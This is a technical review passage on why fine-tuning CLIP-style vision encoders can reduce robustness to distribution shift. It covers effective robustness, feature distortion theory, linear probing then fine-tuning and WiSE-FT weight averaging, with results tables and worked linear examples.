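Two published baselines for ViT-B/16 both reach 81.3% on ImageNet after ordinary fine-tuning but differ on other data. The one reported by Wortsman and colleagues scores 65.6% on ImageNet-R and 36.7% on ImageNet-A. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier paper's baseline, which scores 71.3% and 44.5%. Averaged over ImageNet-V2, R, Sketch and A, the first baseline scores 54.9% and the second 59.1%, compared with about 59.4% for the zero-shot model. Fine-tuning thus lowers average accuracy by about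 4.5 points in the first case and by almost nothing in the second, probably because the training settings differed. A new method that beats ordinary fine-tuning by four points may owe its lead to the choice of baseline, so its margin over the zero-shot model is the safer figure.

### How effective robustness changes during training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) ran two groups of experiments. They measured effective robustness after every epoch to capture changes that a comparison before and after fine-tuning would miss.

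- **Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.** The models were AlexNet, VGG-11, three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, and a Wide ResNet, all pre-trained on ImageNet, together with several Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT is a family of large ResNets from Google. The shifted data were CIFAR-10.1, a fresh test set collected in the same way as CIFAR-10.
- **Fine-tuning on ImageNet.** These models were BiT ResNets pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images. The shifted data were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

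In both groups, the effective robustness of pre-trained models rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. By the end of training, the largest BiT model had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2, though it kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. The peak was higher for larger models and for larger, more varied pre-training sets. The pattern held across learning rates and loss functions, and when only the last layer was trained.

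Accuracy on shifted data kept rising while effective robustness fell. These runs began with an untrained classifier for the new classes, so accuracy on both reference and shifted data started low and climbed. Shifted accuracy rose less than the usual trend predicts from the gain in reference accuracy, so the model moved back towards the trend line. Stopping when effective robustness peaked would have given a model further above the line but less accurate.

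At its peak, the model differed qualitatively from standard ones. The images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong made up 4.8% of the ImageNet test set. The best BiT model classified 10% of them (237 images) correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues inspected the 237 images by hand and saw no common pattern.

They also tried to stop the decline, without success. One attempt mixed ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without the added images, ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time the model reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Adding them kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness. Maintaining accuracy on the pre-training task was therefore not enough to maintain robustness, at least for a small network and a shifted set that closely resembles the reference data. Keeping the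 original classifier's labels and varying the difficulty of the training images did not help either.

### Two opposing effects

The definition of effective robustness makes it possible to split the change in shifted accuracy into two parts. Let a₀ and a₁ be reference accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ the corresponding effective robustness. Shifted accuracy is β(a) + ρ, so relative robustness is

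$$\tau = \big[\beta(a_1) - \beta(a_0)\big] - \big[\rho_0 - \rho_1\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain in shifted accuracy that usually comes with higher reference accuracy. The second is the effective robustness lost during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowers shifted accuracy when this loss is larger than the gain.

For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues report a fitted line with a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale. For the large CLIP model of Wortsman and colleagues, this line gives a baseline of 64.7% before fine-tuning and 76.9% after, a gain of 12.2 points. Effective robustness drops from 5.8 points to −0.1, a loss of 5.9, which leaves the net rise of 6.3 points shown in the table. CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2 disappears, but the gain in reference accuracy more than makes up for it.

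BASIC-L, a larger model of the same type from Google, has less room to improve on ImageNet. Its zero-shot accuracy is already 85.6%, and fine-tuning raises it only to 87.5%. On ImageNet-V2, the baseline rises by 2.6 points but effective robustness falls by 3.3, so accuracy drops even on the set with the mildest shift of the five. The table gives Wortsman and colleagues' figures for several such models, where "shifted" is the average over the same five sets as before.

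| Model | ImageNet, before → after | Shifted, before → after | Change in shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 pre-trained on JFT | 72.9 → 85.4 | 65.3 → 69.8 | +4.5 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 → 88.2 | 74.6 → 75.0 | +0.4 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 → 86.2 | 74.5 → 73.2 | −1.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 → 81.3 | 58.1 → 53.8 | −4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 76.6 → 86.2 | 73.4 → 68.6 | −4.8 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 → 87.5 | 84.1 → 76.3 | −7.8 |

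The model with the highest starting accuracy loses the most, but starting accuracy only partly explains the order of the losses. CLIP ViT-B/16 starts lowest and loses 4.3 points, while ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, starts 16 points higher and loses nothing on average. The training recipes also differ: ALIGN's learning rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and BASIC-L's fine-tuning used the contrastive loss and half of ImageNet's training images. Because the learning rate alone can have a large effect, the table can't separate the effect of the model from that of the recipe.

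### Where the zero-shot model is weak

Fine-tuning helps most clearly on iWildCam, which consists of camera-trap pictures, and FMoW, which consists of satellite images. The usual score for iWildCam is macro F1, which averages the F1 score over species so that rare species count as much as common ones. For FMoW, the shifted score is usually accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. Each cell below gives the reference score, then the shifted score.

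| CLIP model | iWildCam, zero-shot | iWildCam, fine-tuned | FMoW, zero-shot | FMoW, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 4.1 / 6.6 | 42.6 / 25.4 | 16.3 / 17.8 | 60.9 / 55.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 47.2 / 35.6 | 20.4 / 18.7 | 68.6 / 40.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336 | 15.1 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 39.9 | 28.0 / 23.8 | 73.3 / 46.0 |

The ViT-B/16 figures come from Morelli and colleagues, and those for ViT-L/14@336 from Wortsman and colleagues. The first row comes from *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which reports overall accuracy on FMoW, not accuracy in the worst region. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues chose each learning rate by its score on shifted data, which makes their fine-tuned figures somewhat optimistic, but not by enough to account for gains of this size.

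A small amount of training data brings much of the benefit of fine-tuning. With 3% of the training images, the ViT-B/32 model reached 37.9% on FMoW's shifted data, over twice its zero-shot accuracy, and 18.2 on iWildCam, nearly three times its zero-shot score. The comparison with linear probes also differs from the one on ImageNet. On FMoW's shifted data, a probe trained on all the images reached 40.4% and end-to-end fine-tuning reached 55.6%, so changing the encoder helped considerably. The gap was smaller on iWildCam, where the probe scored 23.5 and fine-tuning 25.4. CLIP's original features evidently lack some of what satellite images require, and preserving them unchanged would have lowered accuracy on both reference and shifted data.

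Fine-tuning still improves accuracy more on the reference data than on the shifted data. Before fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 model did slightly better on FMoW's shifted images than on its reference images. Afterwards, it did 5.3 points worse on the shifted images than on the reference images. Relative robustness is still strongly positive because the model's accuracy was so low to begin with.

Fine-tuning is likely to reduce accuracy on shifted data when the zero-shot model is already good on that data and the reference data offer little that carries over to it, as with ImageNet photographs and the renditions in ImageNet-R. A strong zero-shot model can still improve if the two datasets are similar enough that what it learns from one applies to the other. CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-10.1 accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot model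 from 92.5% to 95.9%.

The same holds when the model is fine-tuned on drawings. DomainNet contains pictures of the same classes in several styles. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on its sketches. None of the existing methods they compared, including those designed to prevent this loss, beat the zero-shot model on photographs, paintings and clip art. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on the size of the shift. On the most extreme datasets it tested, every form of end-to-end fine-tuning was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP.

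### Newer encoders

SigLIP 2, an image–text model that Google released in 2025, shows the same pattern as CLIP, with larger drops in accuracy. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned its ViT-B/16 version on ImageNet. They also give figures for CLIP ViT-L/14, whose zero-shot average on the four shifted sets is nearly the same as that of the SigLIP 2 model.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average of the four shifted sets |
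|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75.6 | 69.9 | 87.9 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 84.7 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 65.2 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 78.5 | 71.3 | 91.7 | 68.9 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 82.8 | 72.3 | 75.1 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 60.5 |

SigLIP 2 gains 4.3 points on ImageNet and loses 11.3 on average across the shifted datasets, whereas CLIP gains 9.1 and loses 6.8. On the fitted line for ImageNet-V2, SigLIP 2's effective robustness falls from 4.4 points to zero, much as CLIP's did. A better starting model therefore has less room to improve on ImageNet, with no evident protection against the loss on shifted data. The exact size of the drop is less certain because it comes from a single baseline, and a different learning rate could change it considerably.

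Meta's DINOv3 is an image encoder trained without labels or captions, so the natural baseline for fine-tuning it is a classifier trained on the frozen encoder. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a DINOv3 ViT-L on iWildCam, FMoW, microscope images of cells and chest X-rays. Fine-tuning the whole model gave inconsistent gains over the frozen encoder and did worse on iWildCam, where fine-tuning had more than tripled the ViT-B/16 CLIP model's shifted score. The DINOv3 baseline was much harder to beat than the CLIP one, which relied on class names, because the small DINOv3 classifier was trained on iWildCam labels and could weigh different parts of the image.

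Frozen encoders can now also compete with a fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet itself. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% on ImageNet and 86.9% on ImageNet-A for its largest version, compared with 86.2% and 65.4% for the fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 82.8% on four shifted ImageNet sets for Meta's Perception Encoder, using a probe trained on 16 images per class. Neither result measures the effect of end-to-end fine-tuning on these encoders, but both raise the accuracy that a fine-tuned model has to match.

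## Why fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features

Training CLIP further on ImageNet slightly reduces its accuracy on shifted data if only the classifier changes, and reduces it much more if the encoder changes too. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed feature distortion theory to explain this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They consider fine-tuning that starts with a random classifier on top of a good encoder. While the classifier is still poor, gradient descent also changes the encoder, altering the features of training images more than those of unfamiliar images. The finished classifier fits the altered features, so it makes errors on images whose features changed less.

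Kumar and colleagues proved this for linear networks and found supporting evidence in networks used in practice. Later tests on CLIP, where fine-tuning can start from a classifier built from class names, support only part of the theory.

### A two-layer linear network

The theory replaces the image encoder with a matrix. An input x consists of d numbers, a k × d matrix B turns it into k features, and a vector v, called the head, combines the features into a prediction:

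$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The head corresponds to the classifier W, except that it outputs one number instead of a score for each class. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, Y their labels and r = XB<sup>⊤</sup>v − Y the current errors. Training minimises the squared error ‖r‖², whose gradients are

$$\nabla_v = 2BX^\top r, \qquad \nabla_B = 2\,v\,r^\top X$$

A linear probe updates only v, while fine-tuning updates both v and B. Kumar and colleagues analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

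Suppose a direction u is orthogonal to every training input. Then Xu = 0, so ∇<sub>B</sub>u = 0 and the features Bu never change. Fine-tuning can therefore change features only along directions that occur in the training data. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

The head and the features also change together. Under gradient flow, vv<sup>⊤</sup> and BB<sup>⊤</sup> have the same time derivative, so their difference stays constant:

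$$v v^\top - B B^\top = v_0 v_0^\top - B_0 B_0^\top$$

A head that starts near zero must grow to fit the labels, and B must then grow too, but only along the directions in the training data. Lowering the learning rate does not prevent this in the linear model, because the identity already applies to infinitely small steps.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose the correct prediction is x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pre-training has found the right direction, B = (1, 1)/√2, so the head only has to learn the scale. The head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1.

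A linear probe keeps B fixed and solves v/√2 = 1, which gives v = √2. The resulting weights are (1, 1), so the model is also correct on inputs with nonzero x₂, even though x₂ was zero in training.

Fine-tuning changes b₁, the first entry of B, but leaves b₂ at 0.707 because the training input has no second component. The conserved quantity is v² − b₁² = −1/2, and training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ gives

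$$b_1^4 - \tfrac{1}{2} b_1^2 - 1 = 0$$

with the solution b₁ ≈ 1.132, and hence v ≈ 0.884. The weight on x₂ is vb₂ ≈ 0.625 instead of 1. The model fits its training example perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.625. Because b₁ grew by 60%, the head could fit the label without reaching √2, the value that x₂ needs.

Repeating the calculation with other starting values shows how much the initial head matters.

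| Head at the start | b₁ at the end | Head at the end | Weight on x₂ (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.132 | 0.884 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.800 |
| √2, from the linear probe | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 1.941 | 1.372 |

The probe's advantage also depends on good features. If B instead starts at (1, 3)/√10, the probe has to keep this wrong ratio and ends with weights (1, 3). Fine-tuning from a head of 0 ends with about (1, 0.93), which is much closer to the true weights.

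### The lower bound on shifted error

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem (Theorem 3.3) extends the example to many dimensions. It makes these assumptions:

- **Good features.** The labels follow y = v<sub>★</sub><sup>⊤</sup>B<sub>★</sub>x exactly, and the pre-trained B₀ lies within a distance ε of B<sub>★</sub>, up to a rotation. Both matrices have orthonormal rows.
- **A large shift.** The training inputs span a subspace S of dimension m, with m < d − k, while the shifted inputs extend in every direction. Formally, their second-moment matrix Σ = E[xx<sup>⊤</sup>] is invertible. Kumar and colleagues suggest thinking of d as 10,000, m as 5,000 and k as 100.
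- **A poorly aligned head.** The initial head v₀ differs from v<sub>★</sub>, as measured by φ² = |(v₀<sup>⊤</sup>v<sub>★</sub>)² − (v<sub>★</sub><sup>⊤</sup>v<sub>★</sub>)²|.

Let w<sub>★</sub> = B<sub>★</sub><sup>⊤</sup>v<sub>★</sub> be the true weights, R₀ the space spanned by the rows of B₀, and S<sup>⊥</sup> the set of directions absent from the training data. If cos θ<sub>max</sub>(R₀, S<sup>⊥</sup>) is above zero, then at every time t during fine-tuning

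$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{shift}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right)$$

L<sub>shift</sub> is the mean squared error on shifted data, and σ<sub>min</sub>(Σ) is small if the shifted inputs barely extend in some direction. θ<sub>max</sub> is the largest of the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces. The theorem implies that when the features are good, the shift is large and the initial head is poorly aligned, the error on shifted data stays above a certain level throughout fine-tuning. If ε is larger than the first term in the brackets, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem rules nothing out.

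The two-input example has one dimension too few to satisfy the condition m < d − k, but the inequality still holds. With Σ equal to the identity matrix, the right-hand side is about 0.24, and the root-mean-square error at the end of training is 0.375.

The proof relies on the conserved difference. Features along S<sup>⊥</sup> never change, so the model can predict correctly along S<sup>⊥</sup> only if the head gets close to v<sub>★</sub>. A head that starts far from v<sub>★</sub> has to change a lot to get close, which changes the features along S and makes the predictions along S wrong. The model therefore errs on some inputs whether or not the head gets close to v<sub>★</sub>.

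Kumar and colleagues also found that as the pre-trained features approach perfection, the linear probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning. Except in degenerate cases, fine-tuning has lower error on reference data whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training examples exactly.

### Fitting the head first

If a poor initial head causes the damage, starting with a better one should reduce it. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) first fits a linear probe on the frozen encoder, then trains the whole network starting from that head. Practitioners were already using this as a rule of thumb before Kumar and colleagues proposed it for robustness.

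In the two-input example, the probe fits the training point exactly, so all gradients are zero and the second stage leaves the weights at (1, 1). Kumar and colleagues proved the same result for any problem in this setting with perfect features. On real data, the probe usually leaves some training error, so the second stage changes the encoder. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on the error on shifted data in that case.

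They compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts, with a random initial head for ordinary fine-tuning. Several of the datasets are new here:

- **Living-17 and Entity-30** group ImageNet classes into broader categories and test on different members of each. The training images of bears might show black bears and sloth bears, for example, and the test images brown bears and polar bears.
- **DomainNet** had 40 classes in this experiment, with sketches for training and photographs, paintings and clip art for testing.
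- **FMoW** had North American satellite images for training and African and European ones for testing.

The encoder was CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and CLIP's ResNet-50 for DomainNet. The other encoders were ResNet-50s pre-trained on unlabelled images, mostly with MoCo-v2. Kumar and colleagues chose the settings by reference accuracy. The table gives accuracy on shifted data. Its ImageNet row averages four of the ten shifts, and the LP-FT figure in that row was calculated from the overall average.

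| Reference → shifted data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet → V2, R, Sketch, A | 48.1 | 58.1 | about 60.5 |
| **Average of the ten shifts** | **59.3** | **66.2** | **68.9** |

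The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. It lost on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were built to closely resemble the reference data, whereas the theory applies only to large shifts. The probe's lead on shifted data comes mainly from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it was ahead by 18 to 24 points. On reference data, average accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for the probe and 85.7% for LP-FT.

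The quality of the features mattered too. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 comparison with a MoCo-v1 encoder that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on shifted data and the probe reached 66%. Feature quality also helps explain why the probe outperformed fine-tuning on FMoW in their experiment but did clearly worse when Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used CLIP. Kumar and colleagues' encoder had already learned from unlabelled FMoW images, so its features suited satellite pictures better than CLIP's did.

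When Kumar and colleagues tested CLIP encoders on Living-17, LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) closed most of the accuracy gap between fine-tuning and linear probing under distribution shift. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on the shifted data was 81.5% after fine-tuning, 86.1% after LP-FT and 87.6% after linear probing.

The ImageNet comparison does not isolate the effect of the head. Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for ordinary fine-tuning, but from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LP-FT, because LP-FT had seemed to work best at lower rates in their other experiments. They report that the comparison was not very sensitive to this choice, but lower rates also limit how far the encoder moves, which may explain part of LP-FT's lead.

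### Feature distances and early stopping

To test the mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured feature distance, which is the average Euclidean distance between an image's features before and after training. The values below are multiplied by 100. The encoders differ between datasets, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning, reference | Fine-tuning, shifted | LP-FT, reference | LP-FT, shifted |
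|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

LP-FT changed the features far less than ordinary fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts. The evidence that fine-tuning changes features unevenly is weaker. Fine-tuning moved reference features further than shifted ones on every dataset except FMoW, but the gap was modest. On Entity-30, Living-17 and DomainNet, the shifted features moved 77% to 89% as far as the reference features. In the linear model, features orthogonal to the training data would not move at all, so real shifted images evidently have a lot in common with the training images.

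The theorem covers every moment of training, so stopping early to avoid overfitting the reference data should not be enough. Kumar and colleagues checked this by choosing the learning rate and stopping point on the shifted test data. Fine-tuning's average accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%, still below the probe's 67.1% when its settings were chosen the same way. FMoW was again an exception, with 40.2% for fine-tuning and 37.1% for the probe.

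### CLIP with a head built from class names

CLIP does not need a random head because its text encoder supplies one that already works. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from this head, but their largest CLIP model still lost 4.8 points on shifted data. Some loss is consistent with the theory because the head is good but imperfect. In the two-input example, starting the head at 1 instead of 0 reduces the error but does not remove it. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 mislabels almost a third of ImageNet's images, which leaves many training errors to drive changes in the encoder.

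In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) tested how much the starting head matters by fine-tuning three sizes of CLIP's Vision Transformer with a head initialized to zeros, from a linear probe or from the text encoder. One set of runs used ImageNet. The other used DomainNet, with photographs as reference data and paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches as shifted data. These are the results for ViT-B/16, where "shifted" is the average of four test sets.

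| Model | DomainNet, reference | DomainNet, shifted | ImageNet, reference | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuned from a head of zeros | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| LP-FT | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned from the text head | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |

Starting with the text head instead of a head of zeros improved results by 1.7 points on DomainNet's shifted data and 1.5 points on ImageNet's. These gains recover only about a third of the loss on DomainNet and two-fifths on ImageNet.

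LP-FT did worst on shifted data, as it did for the other two model sizes. The linear probe's result suggests a reason. On DomainNet, the probe scored 10.8 points below the zero-shot model on shifted data. Both use the same encoder, so the drop comes entirely from fitting the head to photographs. In Kumar and colleagues' model, a single head is correct for all inputs, so with perfect features a probe fitted to the reference data also works on shifted data. That assumption fails here, and LP-FT starts from a head that has already lost robustness, which training the encoder afterwards does not restore.

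Nam and colleagues also repeated the distance measurements. On DomainNet, features of shifted images moved further than those of reference images, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and on ImageNet there was no notable difference. LP-FT moved features less than fine-tuning from a head initialized to zeros, but it was less accurate on shifted data, so smaller feature changes were not enough for robustness. They suggest that two of the theory's assumptions fail for CLIP: that the network is linear, and that shifted data are orthogonal to the training data.

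The two papers' results differ even with the same encoder and shifted test sets. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues got 48.1% with a random head and about 60.5% with LP-FT, while Nam and colleagues got 55.6% with a head of zeros and 53.3% with LP-FT. Differences in training probably explain much of this. Nam and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, well below the rates that Kumar and colleagues tried for ordinary fine-tuning. With these settings, even an uninformative head of zeros scored 7.5 points higher than Kumar and colleagues' random head. The large advantage of LP-FT in Kumar and colleagues' results may therefore come in large part from comparing it with a particularly damaging version of ordinary fine-tuning.

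As an alternative explanation, Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the match between CLIP's image and text vectors. They measure this with 10,000 random strings of text tokens *s*. With g₀ for the original image encoder, g for the fine-tuned one and h for the text encoder, they calculate

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\Big[\big(\langle g(x), h(s)\rangle - \langle g_0(x), h(s)\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

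and call it the energy gap. Among the methods they compared, those with a smaller gap kept more of their reference accuracy on shifted data. Lipsum-FT, their own method, adds a penalty on this gap to the training loss.

The energy gap is a kind of feature distance that gives more weight to changes along directions where text vectors are large. It may be a better measure than plain distance because it gives less weight to changes that hardly affect the match with text. But most of the methods in the comparison were designed to stay close to the zero-shot model, so the correlation cannot establish whether the match with text is the cause or whether any form of closeness would have the same effect.

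### The size of the head

A linear probe also changes the size of the head. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that this affects how far the features move. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network's response to small changes in its parameters by a linear function. For a short run of training with learning rate η, the change in the features of an image x is

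$$g(x) - g_0(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, W_0\, \delta_i$$

W₀ is the initial head, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the one-hot label of training example x<sub>i</sub> minus the predicted probabilities. The kernel K(x, x<sub>i</sub>) measures how strongly an update on x<sub>i</sub> also changes the features of x.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a good head makes δ<sub>i</sub> small, but the size of the head, W₀, also matters. The change in the class scores includes the term W₀<sup>⊤</sup>K(x, x<sub>i</sub>)W₀δ<sub>i</sub>, which contains the head twice. For the same δ<sub>i</sub>, doubling the head therefore doubles the change in the features but quadruples this part of the change in the scores. As a result, a large head can reach the required scores with less change in the features.

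Probing enlarges the head because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct scores grow, and probing can raise the scores only by changing the head. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the head's norm from 0.78 to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. However, large scores make a model overconfident, though dividing all scores by a constant corrects most of this without affecting accuracy.

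The kernel could also reconcile the theory with the measurements on CLIP. For a linear encoder, K(x, x<sub>i</sub>) is the inner product of x and x<sub>i</sub> times the identity matrix. It is therefore zero for orthogonal inputs, which gives Kumar and colleagues' result. In a deep network, the kernel between a photograph of a dog and a drawing of one need not be small, since the features of both may depend on the same parameters. An update made for the photograph would then change the features of the drawing too, as Nam and colleagues observed. This explanation is still a conjecture for vision models, because Tomihari and Sato tested only language models and their approximation covers only a short stretch of training.

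### When the features have to change

Preserving pre-trained features is a good strategy only if they already contain what the new task needs. For cases where they do not, *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) recommends stopping the probe before it converges, so that the remaining errors still cause the encoder to adapt. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) addresses a different weakness of LP-FT, its tendency to rely on the simplest cue that separates the training classes. The paper proposes variants that encourage the model to use more complex features, for example by averaging several classifiers that depend on different features.

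Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how a network can learn new features while keeping its old ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exact errors for diagonal linear networks, a simplified type in which each input has its own chain of weights. Depending on their initial weights, these networks fall into four regimes that differ in how well they reuse old features and learn new ones. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network do both, which helps on tasks that need only some of the pre-trained features.

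*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a nonlinear network that has learned m features in pre-training and needs one more. In the analysis, the output weights adapt almost instantly while the hidden layer changes slowly. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the network then learns the missing feature and leaves the others intact. The number of examples it needs grows with the input dimension d but not with m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of md examples.

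Boursier and Flammarion also simulated a network with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. To measure distortion, they refitted the output weights to the pre-training task and recorded the error, much as a fresh linear probe measures concept forgetting. LP-FT did well at first but ended up distorting the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that LP-FT only delays the distortion. The probe sets the output weights to compensate for the missing feature. As the network learns that feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. Using a lower learning rate for the hidden layer or penalizing how far its weights moved prevented nearly all of the distortion. Both methods gave lower test error than LP-FT but took more passes through the data.

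Kumar and colleagues had tried similar remedies on Living-17 and found the reverse order. LP-FT reached 82.6% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 80.4% for using a learning rate ten times higher for the head, 80.0% for penalising how far the encoder's weights moved, and 77.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their encoder had learned from unlabelled ImageNet images, and Living-17 consists of ImageNet animals, so the encoder probably had few new features to learn. Boursier and Flammarion's simulation requires a new feature by design. Its test data come from the same distribution as its training data, so it measures forgetting and ordinary test error but not robustness to a shift.

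## Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights

Changing the head that fine-tuning starts from recovers only part of the robustness CLIP loses. Wortsman and colleagues leave ordinary fine-tuning as it is and correct the model afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), averages the parameters θ₀ of the zero-shot model with the parameters θ₁ of the fine-tuned one, entry by entry:

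$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The parameters include both the encoder and the head. Because fine-tuning starts from the head built from class names, the two heads have the same shape and their columns represent the same classes. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute, and trying another α requires no retraining.

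Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives θ<sub>α</sub> − θ₀ = α(θ₁ − θ₀), and therefore

$$\lVert \theta_\alpha - \theta_0 \rVert = \alpha\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_0 \rVert$$

Averaging shrinks the weight distance by exactly the factor α. At α = 0.5, it undoes half of the change in every parameter.

If fine-tuning changed only the head, from W₀ to W₁, the class scores are

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1$$

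so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. After end-to-end fine-tuning this no longer holds, because the encoder's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

### Results on ImageNet and its shifted versions

The table gives accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14@336 after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet. "Shifted" is the average over the same five shifted sets as before.

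| α | 0 (zero-shot) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Shifted | 73.4 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 68.6 |

WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on shifted data. Tossing a coin for each image to choose between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models would score 81.4% and 71.0%, halfway between the two. WiSE-FT also beats both models on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets. However, it still loses some of CLIP's advantage over the usual trend. Measured against the fitted line for ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot model and −0.1 for the fine-tuned one.

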